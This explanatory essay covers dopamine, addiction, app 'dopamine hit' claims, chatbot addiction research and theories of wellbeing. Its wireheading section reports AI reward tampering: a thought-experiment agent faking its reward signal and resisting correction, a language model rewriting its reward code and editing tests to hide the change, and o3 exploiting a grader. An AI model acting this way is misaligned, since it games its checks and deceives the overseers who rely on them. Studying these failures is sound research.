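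These rats could still gain and lose a liking for something, even though they did nothing to obtain it, so their reactions were more than a fixed reflex. They gaped at a sweet taste after the experimenters trained them to associate it with illness. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their positive reactions to another sweet taste.

When researchers stimulated rats' dopamine systems, the rats worked harder for food or ate more of it, but their facial reactions showed no increase in pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues concluded that dopamine produces wanting, a motivational pull towards a reward and the cues associated with it. They call this incentive salience.

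Wanting in this sense differs from a considered desire. The two usually go together, with wanting making the desire urgent, but they can conflict. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) gives the example of addiction, in which a person can still feel drawn to a drug that they would, on reflection, choose not to take.

Rats normally touch an electrified rod once or twice and then keep away. When researchers stimulated a part of the amygdala that recruits the wanting system each time a rat came near the rod, the rats kept returning to touch it despite repeated shocks, and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the researchers instead paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, the rats pursued the paired reward and ignored the other. Robinson and Berridge point out that the stimulation did not make anything more pleasant, and that the shocks remained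 unpleasant.

Facial reactions are an imperfect measure because nobody can know what a rat feels. Berridge discusses an objection from the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who regards verbal report as the best evidence of emotion and thinks animals may react without feeling anything. Human studies partly answer this objection. Reducing dopamine activity lowers how much people say they want rewards, including drugs, but not how much they say they like them. People with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, rated sugar, chocolate and vanilla milkshakes as highly as healthy people did, even when they were apathetic about getting them.

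People may also be poor judges of what they want. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either and said both were worthless. They also said they were trying the two equally, but they pressed much more often for cocaine. In another experiment, researchers showed thirsty volunteers happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and offered to pay more for it, though their reported mood did not change.

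Wanting and liking are less separate for some pleasures than for others. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 people a drug that raises dopamine, one that blocks some of its receptors, and a placebo, on different days. The first drug increased the pleasure they took in music and the second reduced it. The study was small, and because music unfolds as a series of expectations, wanting and liking may be hard to distinguish while listening to it. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that dopamine never affects pleasure.

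Illness can also impair liking, wanting and learning separately. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) reviews evidence that some people with depression still enjoy a pleasant taste but have trouble pursuing rewards or learning from them. Their usual complaint, that they get no pleasure from life, could therefore have several causes.

### Incentive-sensitisation theory

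Robinson and Berridge tried to explain addiction by combining the idea that dopamine produces wanting with the finding that repeated, spaced doses of drugs such as cocaine or amphetamine can make the dopamine system more reactive. This sensitisation can last for years after the last dose. If dopamine produces wanting, the sight of the drug or a place associated with it should trigger a stronger and stronger urge to take it, whether or not the user still enjoys it. This would explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. If dopamine produced pleasure instead, sensitised users should enjoy the drug more and might need less of it.

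According to the theory, addiction can develop without a fall in pleasure. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. The theory also does not predict that everyone who takes a drug will become addicted. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4 per cent of those who receive opioids for pain develop problematic use. Genes, sex, past stress and the setting all influence who becomes sensitised.

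Several other theories compete with this one. One, associated with George Koob, holds that people with an addiction take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but reply that cocaine can be addictive with only mild withdrawal, and that people relapse without being distressed. Another theory treats addiction as habit. It does not easily explain how ingeniously people raise money and find a supplier, since an automatic routine would not solve new problems every day. A third holds that taking drugs remains a choice, because people cut down when the costs go up. Robinson and Berridge agree that addiction leaves no one powerless in the way a strong wind does, but argue that an intense urge can still distort choice and that, over many temptations, people usually give in.

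Researchers also disagree about whether addiction involves too much dopamine activity or too little. Some brain scans of people with addictions find fewer of one type of dopamine receptor, which looks like a deficit. Robinson and Berridge argue that heavy drug use may cause this difference, and that not every study finds it. They also suggest that sensitisation can go undetected in a laboratory because the usual drug cues are absent. Flight attendants who smoke, for instance, tend to crave cigarettes only towards the end of a long flight.

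Robinson and Berridge judge that 30 years of evidence has strengthened their theory, though they are reviewing their own work. Rat experiments establish that sensitisation happens and increases pursuit, and drug cues produce strong responses in the brains of many people with addictions. But it is still unclear how much of human addiction this explains, compared with distress, poor self-control or a lack of alternatives.

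Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitisation theory originally covered only drugs, but they now think that some people become sensitised to gambling, food or pornography without taking drugs. This extension is more tentative. Most of the support comes from brain scans in which gamblers, for example, respond more strongly to gambling cues than other people do. Scans taken after the problem has developed cannot establish whether sensitisation caused it.

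### Parkinson's patients and people with electrodes

The best human evidence that raising dopamine activity can create new urges comes from a side effect of drugs for Parkinson's disease. Doctors treat the disease with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients on agonists start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, often with no history of doing so. Robinson and Berridge write that up to 45 per cent of patients on agonists may experience strong new urges.

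The rate depends on who counts as affected and for how long researchers follow them:

- Weintraub and colleagues, in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010), surveyed 3,090 patients at a single point in time. They found at least one such disorder in 17.1 per cent of those taking an agonist and 6.9 per cent of those who were not.
- Corvol and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Analysis of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2018), followed 411 patients. Over five years, about 52 per cent of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a problem, against about 12 per cent of those who never had.

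Most patients in the comparison groups were taking other Parkinson's drugs, so these are not rates for untreated disease. When Weintraub and colleagues later screened newly diagnosed patients who had not started treatment, about a fifth had some of these symptoms, no more than among healthy people of similar age, so the disease alone seems an unlikely explanation. Doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to these problems anyway. But in Corvol and colleagues' study the problems gradually resolved after patients stopped the agonist, which makes a causal effect more likely.

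Some patients also take far more levodopa than their doctor prescribed, and visit several neurologists to get it. Robinson and Berridge note that these patients do not necessarily like the medicine more than others. In brain scans, the extra dopamine that levodopa released was related to how much they wanted the drug, not to how much they liked it.

A few people have also been able to stimulate their own brains. In 1972 Moan and Heath described a young man whose electrodes they had connected to a hand-held button. He pressed it up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they took it away. In 1986 Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose thalamic electrode, implanted to treat chronic pain, also gave her erotic sensations. When her use was heaviest, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn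 the dial. She sometimes begged relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

The woman's behaviour resembles wanting that conflicts with a considered desire, but single cases are weak evidence. Both patients had serious conditions before the stimulation began, and doctors wrote about them because they were unusual. Neither report includes dopamine measurements, and the electrodes would have excited many cells besides those that release dopamine. Heath hoped that stimulation would change his patient's homosexuality, an aim that makes the experiment ethically indefensible and gave him a reason to describe the effects as pleasurable.

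### The dispute over what dopamine signals

A prediction error changes what an animal has learned, and so affects its behaviour the next time, whereas incentive salience changes how strongly a cue attracts it now. Berridge and Mike Robinson tested the difference in 2013 by teaching rats that a lever predicted a squirt of intensely salty water. The rats found the water disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, although they had never found the salty water pleasant.

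Under the simple formula, the lever should have kept its low value until the animal had a good experience of salt. A more elaborate learner could recalculate the value without that experience, using what it knows about salt and its own body. The experiment therefore rules out the simplest prediction-error account of motivation, but it does not establish what the dopamine neurons compute.

Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats were more attracted to a cue that brought a reward half the time than to one that always brought it, even though the uncertain cue should have half the value.

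In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong and colleagues proposed a newer account, in which animals learn mostly by looking back from important events to their likely causes rather than forward from cues to rewards, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. Suppose that a light comes before every drop of juice, but only half of the flashes lead to juice. Looking forward from the light, the chance of juice is 50 per cent, but looking back from the juice, the chance that a light preceded it is 100 per cent. The researchers tested their account in mice, in situations where it implies different results from the prediction-error account. In one test, sugar water came repeatedly at random times, and the dopamine response to it grew with experience. A standard prediction error should have stayed the same or shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar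 water in that setting.

Defenders of prediction errors have responded with their own experiments. Qian and colleagues, in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), taught mice that an odour predicted water, then gave them extra water between trials. The mice's dopamine response to the odour fell when the extra water came without warning, but not when a different odour came before it. The result conflicted with Jeong and colleagues' model but fitted a prediction-error model that includes what the animal expects between trials. If water without warning raises that background expectation from 0 to 0.4, for instance, an odour worth 1 produces an error of 0.6. Water that has its own cue leaves the background expectation low.

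This shows that the prediction-error account can pass a hard test, but partly because researchers can adjust its assumptions about how an animal divides up its situation. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (2024), Gershman and colleagues accept that the original theory is probably too simple. They argue that modified versions explain several findings that are hard to reconcile with the original, such as dopamine's gradual rise as an animal approaches a reward, but that other findings will need a different explanation. Dopamine may well do more than one job, since different groups of dopamine neurons connect to different parts of the brain.

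Both too little and too much dopamine activity can suppress appetite, so more activity does not reliably mean more pursuit. Mice that cannot make dopamine starve unless they receive daily levodopa. *Phasic Stimulation of Midbrain Dopamine Neuron Activity Reduces Salt Consumption* reports that mice ate or drank less of what they needed when researchers strongly stimulated their dopamine neurons. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, places the calculation of reward value in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, rather than in dopamine neurons.

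Dopamine is not a measure of pleasure on any of these accounts. If it signals prediction errors, it does not respond to good things that arrive exactly as expected. If it signals incentive salience, it can draw a rat to a rod that hurts it. If it marks events whose causes are worth learning, those events need not be pleasant. Dopamine is an even worse measure of wellbeing, which depends on things such as health and friendship that can go well for years while bringing few surprises.

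## How the dopamine analogy is used and criticised

Writers on technology use dopamine to support several claims. Former technology executives and popular books have claimed that apps keep people coming back by giving them "dopamine hits". Some AI researchers compare a system that tampers with its own reward to an addict, and call this tampering wireheading. John and colleagues argue more generally that brain reward is itself a proxy and that addiction is one way it fails. These claims need different evidence, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

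### "Dopamine hits" from apps

In November 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, told the news site Axios that the people who built apps like Facebook had asked how to take up as much of users' time and attention as possible. Their answer, he said, was to give users "a little dopamine hit every once in a while" through likes and comments. The same month Chamath Palihapitiya, who had led Facebook's user growth, told an audience at Stanford that "short-term, dopamine-driven feedback loops" were destroying how society works.

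Popular books have spread the idea, though they differ on what dopamine does. Daniel Lieberman and Michael Long's *The Molecule of More* (2018) links dopamine to wanting things one does not yet have. *Dopamine Nation* (2021), by the psychiatrist Anna Lembke, compares the smartphone to a hypodermic needle and describes pleasure and pain as a balance that repeated indulgence tips towards pain.

As an argument, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

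1. Likes, messages and similar events make users' dopamine neurons fire.
2. This makes users return to the app whether or not they benefit from it.
3. The company adjusts the app so that people return as often as possible.
4. Users therefore spend more time in the app than is good for them.

The conclusion also needs the premise that the extra time harms users more than it benefits them. The executives' remarks are evidence only for premise 3, and Parker's remark is weak evidence even for that, because he stepped down as president in 2005 and Facebook introduced its like button in 2009. Neither man cited any measurements of users' dopamine.

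Critics often reply that dopamine is not pleasure. Evidence that wanting can occur without liking does count against the idea of a dopamine "hit" as a burst of pleasure, but the argument doesn't depend on that idea. If dopamine produces wanting, a learner could keep opening a language app long after her streak had stopped giving her any satisfaction, which would be worse for her than returning to something she enjoyed. The objection does show that heavy use is poor evidence of whether users enjoy an app.

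The objection that good activities also engage dopamine is harder to answer. A conversation that goes better than expected should produce a prediction error, just as an unexpected like on social media should. Dopamine activity alone therefore cannot distinguish harmful activities from helpful ones, and anyone who compares likes to cocaine has to identify another similarity.

Redish offered a mathematical account of what makes drugs different in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). Redish assumed that a drug such as cocaine adds to the usual prediction error a surge of dopamine, D, that expectation cannot cancel:

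δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

The error never falls below D, so the value of the drug's cue keeps rising. In the earlier juice example, the value of the light levelled off at 1, the worth of the juice. Under the same assumptions, if each dose of a drug is also worth 1 but has a D of 0.5, the value of its cue reaches about 3.1 after ten doses and 25.6 after a hundred.

A like has no obvious equivalent of D, because it can affect dopamine neurons only through what the user sees and expects. If half of someone's posts get a like worth 1, the value they learn to assign to posting should hover around 0.5, since pleasant surprises and disappointments cancel out. Unpredictable likes would then keep producing prediction errors without making posting seem more valuable than it is. This account may be incomplete, because rats can be more attracted to an uncertain cue than to a reliable one.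 Something similar could make unpredictable likes more compelling, though that is an extrapolation from rats to people.

Redish's account has problems even for cocaine. It implies that an animal that already expects the drug after one cue should still learn about a second cue presented alongside the first, because the drug's dopamine surge would cause learning even when the drug is expected. When Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in rats in 2007, the first cue blocked learning about the second, as happens with ordinary rewards.

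Sacco (2024) broadens the drug comparison in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, a published commentary on John and colleagues' theory. He argues that many modern products contain ingredients that artificially increase dopamine release. In his account, the brain's valuation system evolved where resources were limited, so it is poorly prepared for a reward that people can pursue endlessly. The point about ingredients does not apply to notifications, but an app can supply them endlessly at almost no cost. The commentary is short and reports no measurements for particular products.

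The comparison with drugs can also be made without referring to dopamine, so it could hold even if every popular account of dopamine were wrong. A commentary in *Psychiatric Times* (2025) observes that many people use drugs without becoming addicted while others develop a destructive pattern of compulsive use, and argues that the same is true of chatbots, especially among young and vulnerable people. Researchers could test this claim by following users over time, without brain scans.

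### Wireheading in machines

The word "wireheading" refers to the electrodes in experiments like those of Olds and Milner. In AI, it means a system getting reward by interfering with the process that produces the reward, for instance by rewriting the program that calculates its score. The simulated cyclist that rode in circles was not wireheading, because its reward function worked as its designers had written it.

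Cohen, Hutter and Osborne set out the worry in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays how well things are going in the world as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an AI system as its reward. The number on the box and the number the camera sees have always matched, so the system cannot tell from past experience which one determines its reward. It could find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward then matched the paper, it would get the most reward by keeping the paper there and stopping anyone from taking it away.

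The argument assumes that training produces a system that plans to get as much reward as possible. It also assumes that the system is capable enough to discover and alter the process that produces its reward, and that doing so yields more reward than doing the intended task. If these assumptions are true, the system will tamper with its reward when it gets the chance, and may resist correction afterwards.

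The comparison with addiction hides an important difference in how the behaviour starts. Olds's rats first stepped on the pedal by accident, and the current then made them more likely to do it again. The system in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's example infers from what it knows about the camera that placing a piece of paper in front of it might increase its reward, without ever having tried it.

This difference matters for an objection that the AI safety researcher Alex Turner raised in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In common methods for training neural networks, the training program uses reward to strengthen the computations that came before it, and the network need not represent reward at all. Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens habits such as grabbing things that look like rubbish. If the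 AI later works out that pressing the button would make it more likely to press the button in future, it has no evident reason to want that, because its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish, not about the button.

Human behaviour gives Turner's view some support. Someone can know that heroin would be intensely rewarding and have no wish to try it. Addiction usually develops after a person has taken the drug, so it is a poor model for a system that has never tampered with its reward.

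One reply is that some systems pursue reward by design. For example, a program can predict the reward from each of several plans and carry out the plan with the highest prediction. Turner's argument concerns networks whose goals emerge from training, and it does not rule out that some of them will come to seek reward.

Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that training is likely to favour a system that aims at high ratings over one that aims at good work. Human trainers sometimes give high ratings to bad work, and whenever they do, the system that aims at ratings scores better. How strongly training favours that system depends on how often the trainers' mistakes are predictable, and on whether simpler habits already score well enough.

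Experiments have shown that language models rewarded for mild cheating can go on to tamper with the reward itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded behaviour such as flattering users and altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that determined its reward. The model rewrote this code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A comparison model without the earlier training never tampered in 100,000 attempts.

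Cheating is more common in some other settings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in about 30 per cent of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one case, METR asked the model to make a program faster, but the model found and returned the correct answer that the grader had already calculated.

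Denison and colleagues' result is evidence that a model can tamper without first being rewarded for that particular kind of tampering. It does not establish whether a model that rewrites its score is seeking reward or has learned a general habit of passing tests by any available route. The two could lead to different behaviour once training ends and there is no more reward.

### Brain reward as a proxy

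John and colleagues try to use a single vocabulary to describe failures of this kind in brains as well as in machines and institutions. They define a regulator as anything with an apparent goal that rewards or selects agents on the basis of a proxy. Neither the regulator nor the agents have to be people, and the agents need not intend to cheat.

They illustrate this with an episode in Hanoi in 1902, when French colonial officials who feared plague paid residents for every rat they killed. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead. Rats without tails were soon running around the city, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the bounty. John and colleagues fit addiction and reward tampering into the same scheme:

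| Role | Hanoi's rat bounty | Addiction | Reward tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer rats | The person's fitness or wellbeing | Any goal set for an AI system |
| Proxy | Tails delivered | Dopamine signals and the strength of connections between nerve cells | The objective function |
| Regulator | The colonial government | Brain circuits that decide which behaviour takes priority | The system's architecture |
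| Agents | Residents | Representations of actions and things, which compete for attention and time | Possible outcomes |

Their argument begins with three limits on any regulator: it cannot observe a complicated goal directly, cannot predict all the effects of its actions, and must rank its options to choose between them. A brain therefore needs a proxy for value, and dopamine signals are part of that proxy. A proxy comes under pressure to fail when agents gain from raising it and can do so without serving the goal. Drugs make this possible by acting on the dopamine system. They strengthen the brain's representations of drug use whether or not the drug does the person any good, and the person seeks it more.

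John and colleagues add that heavy use reduces the brain's sensitivity to dopamine, so users need larger doses and other activities lose their value. Here they take a side in the dispute over whether addiction involves too much dopamine activity or too little, but the rest of the theory does not depend on this claim. They also point out that most people restrain their impulses to use drugs, and that laws and social pressure can help.

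The theory reinterprets other researchers' findings. It usefully explains how a person's behaviour could drift from their goals without any part of the brain trying to deceive another. But it is less clear that it predicts anything about addiction that existing theories do not. John and colleagues say their assumption that proxies are more likely to fail in more complex systems still needs rigorous testing.

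Some economists would reject the theory. In 1988 Becker and Murphy argued that people who take drugs reveal a preference for taking them, so their behaviour cannot conflict with their preferences. John and colleagues reply that this rules out proxy failure in the brain by assumption. The cocaine users who pressed a button repeatedly for doses they called worthless, and the woman who begged her relatives to limit her access to her brain stimulator, are hard to describe if behaviour and preference always match. Neither case shows which preference to respect when what people do conflicts with what they say they want, and economists still argue about whether governments should steer people away from such choices.

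### Reproduction and wellbeing

Brain reward evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce, so it can fail as a proxy for reproductive success without making anyone's life worse. Sex became pleasurable because it led to offspring, but a couple who use contraception get the pleasure without the offspring and may be better off for it.

John and colleagues respond that their account works whether the goal is fitness or wellbeing, as long as we don't assume that people's choices match their goals. Their definitions do fit both goals, but the two versions need different evidence. Evolution gives us reason to think that brain reward tracked fitness fairly well in the environments where it evolved. It gives us only an indirect reason to think that brain reward ever tracked wellbeing, which is that things such as health and companionship contribute to both. Sacco uses a third goal, survival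 and health. To argue that an app causes proxy failure with respect to its users' wellbeing, a researcher would have to measure how their lives go, and could not rely on findings about dopamine instead.

The choice of goal also affects whether anything corrects the failure. John and colleagues argue that proxies stay closer to their goals when outside pressure selects among the regulators. Animals that badly misjudge what to eat tend to leave fewer descendants, and a firm whose internal targets lead to losses may go bankrupt. But these pressures act on reproduction and profit, so they may not correct a loss of wellbeing that leaves both unchanged. Natural selection is also far too slow to respond to a new drug or app within one person's life.

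### Many needs and a single number

Sacco questions the idea that a brain maximises any single quantity. He describes allostasis, in which the brain continually adjusts the body's targets to balance competing demands, often before a shortage occurs. He adds that people are also motivated by meaning, autonomy and connection with others, which economists' models of utility tend to merge with pleasure. Training a machine, by contrast, often means optimising a single number.

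The contrast is less sharp than it appears. John and colleagues argue that anything that makes consistent choices must in effect rank its options on one scale, but that the scale can combine many inputs. Engineers can likewise build a training reward from several measures.

Brains do have the advantage that the value of a reward changes quickly with need. The rats that suddenly lacked salt approached a lever they had learned to avoid, and food matters less to an animal that has just eaten. Software that receives a reward of 1 for every minute of language practice receives as much for the ninetieth minute as for the first, even if the learner should be asleep by then. Its engineers could limit the reward to the first 20 minutes, but they would have to recognise the need for sleep and choose the limit themselves.

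A brain that balances many needs can still suffer proxy failure, as Sacco accepts in the case of drugs. As a remedy, he proposes rewarding goals such as wellbeing and sustainability directly. John and colleagues' point about observation is a problem for this proposal, because any reward would have to depend on a measure of wellbeing, which would also be a proxy.

### The dispute over the word "addiction"

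Comparisons with drugs encourage people to describe heavy use of an app or chatbot as an addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, summarise the stricter standards that psychologists and psychiatrists apply. A widely used list by the psychologist Mark Griffiths has six components:

- The activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour.
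- It changes their mood.
- They need more of it to get the same effect.
- They feel bad when they cannot do it.
- It conflicts with the rest of their life.
- They try to cut down and fail.

The international diagnosis of gaming disorder requires impaired control over gaming, giving it increasing priority over other activities, and continuing despite harm, typically over 12 months. Chatbot use has no equivalent diagnosis. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), a review of research on problematic AI use, describes how researchers have adapted criteria from gaming, social media and other behaviours.

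People's descriptions of themselves are an unreliable guide to whether they meet such criteria. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood reported a survey of 380 Instagram users in the United States. About 18 per cent agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only about 2 per cent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. In a separate experiment, users who were prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less control over it. Anderson and Wood attribute much frequent use to habit, which can be hard to break without being a disorder.

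Shen and colleagues studied people who had already adopted the label. They searched 14 Reddit forums for discussions of chatbot addiction and collected 794 posts and comments, of which 334 were relevant first-hand accounts. Some of these were severe. One user kept deleting and reinstalling a chatbot app, and described physical pain in the chest when doing anything else. Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom:

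| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with the chatbot | 109 | 55% |
| Conflict with other parts of life | 63 | 32% |
| Failed attempts to cut down | 45 | 23% |
| Distress when not using it | 38 | 19% |
| Use that changes mood | 28 | 14% |

The symptoms the researchers report do not include the remaining item on Griffiths's list, needing more use to get the same effect. They divided most of the accounts into three types: immersion in fictional role-play (125 entries), attachment to a chatbot as a companion (86) and endless questioning (13). They argue that all three depend on how easily a chatbot provides almost anything a user asks for.

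In UBC's press release, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, Shen calls the research the first to make a strong case for AI addiction. The research is good evidence that some people experience their chatbot use as compulsive and harmful, but it provides little evidence of how common this is, because the researchers went looking for such accounts. It also doesn't independently test the diagnosis. When choosing forums and search terms, the researchers treated discussions as relevant if they fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction, which made it likely that many of the accounts they collected would fit too. They did not examine the users clinically or measure anything in their brains.

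*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025) argues against the addiction label and asks for convincing evidence of harm and impaired control before anyone applies it to intensive chatbot use. It notes that researchers had already produced at least four scales for measuring "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders. Such a scale can give an enthusiastic user a high score without establishing that anything is wrong. Shen and colleagues reply that it is a mistake both to treat ordinary behaviour as an illness and to leave real problems undiagnosed.

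In a later review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, the team concluded that people can form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies did not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Turning to a chatbot for reassurance, for example, is not a disorder unless the person loses control of the habit or continues despite harm. The review covered work only up to 2025, so it did not assess Shen and colleagues' study. Its search was not exhaustive, and the team had to check and reconstruct the set of studies because the original search records had not survived. The review does not rule out that better studies would find a disorder.

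Other researchers still consider addiction a useful model. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) suggests that a chatbot's constant attention and apparent understanding may make it unusually compelling to vulnerable people. Vasiliu's *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) discusses instant reinforcement and emotional attachment as possible causes of compulsive use, but does not treat the problem as an established diagnosis.

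A rival explanation is that heavy users are trying to make up for something missing from their lives. *The adaptive ecological trap*, a study of adolescents' dependence on AI, traces this idea to earlier research on internet use. If the idea is right, use should fall when people meet the underlying need elsewhere. Consistent with this, UBC reports that Reddit users who had become emotionally attached to chatbots found real-world relationships the most helpful way to reduce their dependence. If incentive-sensitisation theory is right, strong urges should persist in at least some people even after their circumstances improve. The Reddit users' self-selected accounts cannot show which explanation is right, because people whose urges persisted may have written different posts or none at all.

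The argument against narrow objectives does not depend on whether users are addicted. If millions of people each lost a little sleep to an app, the total harm could be large even if none of them were addicted. Someone could also be preoccupied with a chatbot for a month and suffer little lasting harm. Evidence of addiction would support the claim of net harm mainly because a diagnosis requires damage to the rest of a person's life, and researchers can look for that damage directly.

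The comparison between brains, machines and institutions is stronger for some features of brain reward than for others:

| Feature of brain reward | Machines | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| A signal that stands in for a goal shapes behaviour | Transfers | Transfers |
| Something can raise the signal without serving the goal | Transfers; models have altered or exploited their scoring in tests | Transfers; Hanoi's officials paid people who bred rats |
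| Wanting can continue without enjoyment | Does not transfer; training reward requires no feelings | Does not transfer to the institution itself, only to people in it |
| The body's needs change the value of a reward | Does not transfer unless engineers build it in | Does not transfer unless managers change the measure |
| Repeated drug use can strengthen the pull of cues for years | Untested | Untested |
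| An animal may work for the signal itself | Untested as a general tendency; experiments have several explanations | Untested as a general tendency |

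## Whether wellbeing is more than reward

According to premise 1, narrow objectives must leave out something that matters for wellbeing. Whether this is true of every objective depends partly on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing consisted of a single thing, such as pleasure, engineers who learned to measure it could in principle reward a machine for it and leave nothing out. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divided the main accounts of a good life into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories. Each theory would require a different reward signal.

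### What a signal would have to track

Hedonists think that wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham valued an experience mainly by its intensity and duration. A complete reward signal on his view would record the intensity and duration of every pleasure and pain in a person's life. Ratings of how much the learner enjoyed each Spanish lesson would miss her tiredness the next morning, and her embarrassment the next summer if she still couldn't follow the conversation at dinner. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures also differ in quality, so that reading Shakespeare is worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. A signal based on his view would need to rank kinds of pleasure, and he proposed to take the ranking from people who had experienced both of the kinds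 being compared.

Parfit points out that the pleasures of quenching a strong thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy share no distinctive feeling. He suggests that they are all experiences people want while they are having them, a view he calls Preference-Hedonism. He gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. Judged by a signal that tracked comfort, his refusal would have been a mistake, but according to Preference-Hedonism he was better off without the drugs.

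Desire theories hold that people's lives go better when they get what they want. Parfit rejects the version that includes every desire, because it implies that his life improves when a sick stranger he once hoped would recover does so, even if he never hears about it. A more plausible version counts only desires about one's own life, but even this counts much that the person never experiences. Parfit imagines a parent in exile who never learns that his children's lives have gone badly, partly because of how he raised them. On this version, if he strongly wanted to be a good parent, his life has gone worse. A signal built from a person's own reactions, such as clicks, ratings or brain scans, could not register this.

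The signal would also have to include her reactions to lives she did not lead. Suppose someone stays home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. She might never have regretted the party either, so Parfit concludes that to compare the two evenings we have to know how glad she would have been after each. Similarly, a learner who gives an app five stars after a year can report on the year she had, but not on how she would have felt after a different one.

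An objective list names things that are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the goods might include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and that the bads might include being deceived or manipulated. To track wellbeing on this view, a reward signal would have to measure every item and give each the right weight. Philosophers disagree about which items belong on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can settle this only by reflective judgement, but that hedonists and desire theorists rely on it too.

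Minutes of use, completed lessons and star ratings fall far short of all these requirements, so premise 1 is true of them on every theory. The theories differ on whether it could be false of a much better signal. This is most plausible under hedonism, because all pleasure and pain occur within people's experience and might in principle be added up.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument against hedonism in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person chooses. She floats in a tank, believing that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She does not remember plugging in, and everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

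Nozick expected most people to refuse, and suggested three reasons. People want to do certain things, as well as have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, whereas someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that goes deeper than anything people could make. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Life in the machine would contain more pleasure than the life a person would otherwise have.
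2. If only pleasure and pain affect wellbeing, plugging in would therefore make her life go better.
3. Most reasonable people would refuse to plug in, even if they set aside their duties to others.
4. The best explanation is that they value contact with reality for its own sake.
5. The best explanation of that is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
6. Something other than pleasure and pain therefore affects wellbeing.

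The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* emphasises that steps 4 and 5 are inferences to the best explanation. Either could therefore fail even if everyone refused to plug in. Most people value wealth, for instance, but it does not follow that wealth is good in itself. Nozick later wrote that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. He did not want his argument to rest on the idea that getting what we want is what makes life good.

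Many philosophers considered the argument decisive. From 2010, experiments gave them reasons to doubt steps 3 and 4.

### Reversing the choice

People may refuse the experience machine because they prefer to keep the life they have, whatever it is like. Psychologists call an irrational preference for keeping things as they are status quo bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes a study that rewarded students at random with either a mug or a chocolate bar. Only about 10 per cent swapped when offered the chance. In another study, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability, and about 60 per cent chose the one the researchers had labelled as their current service.

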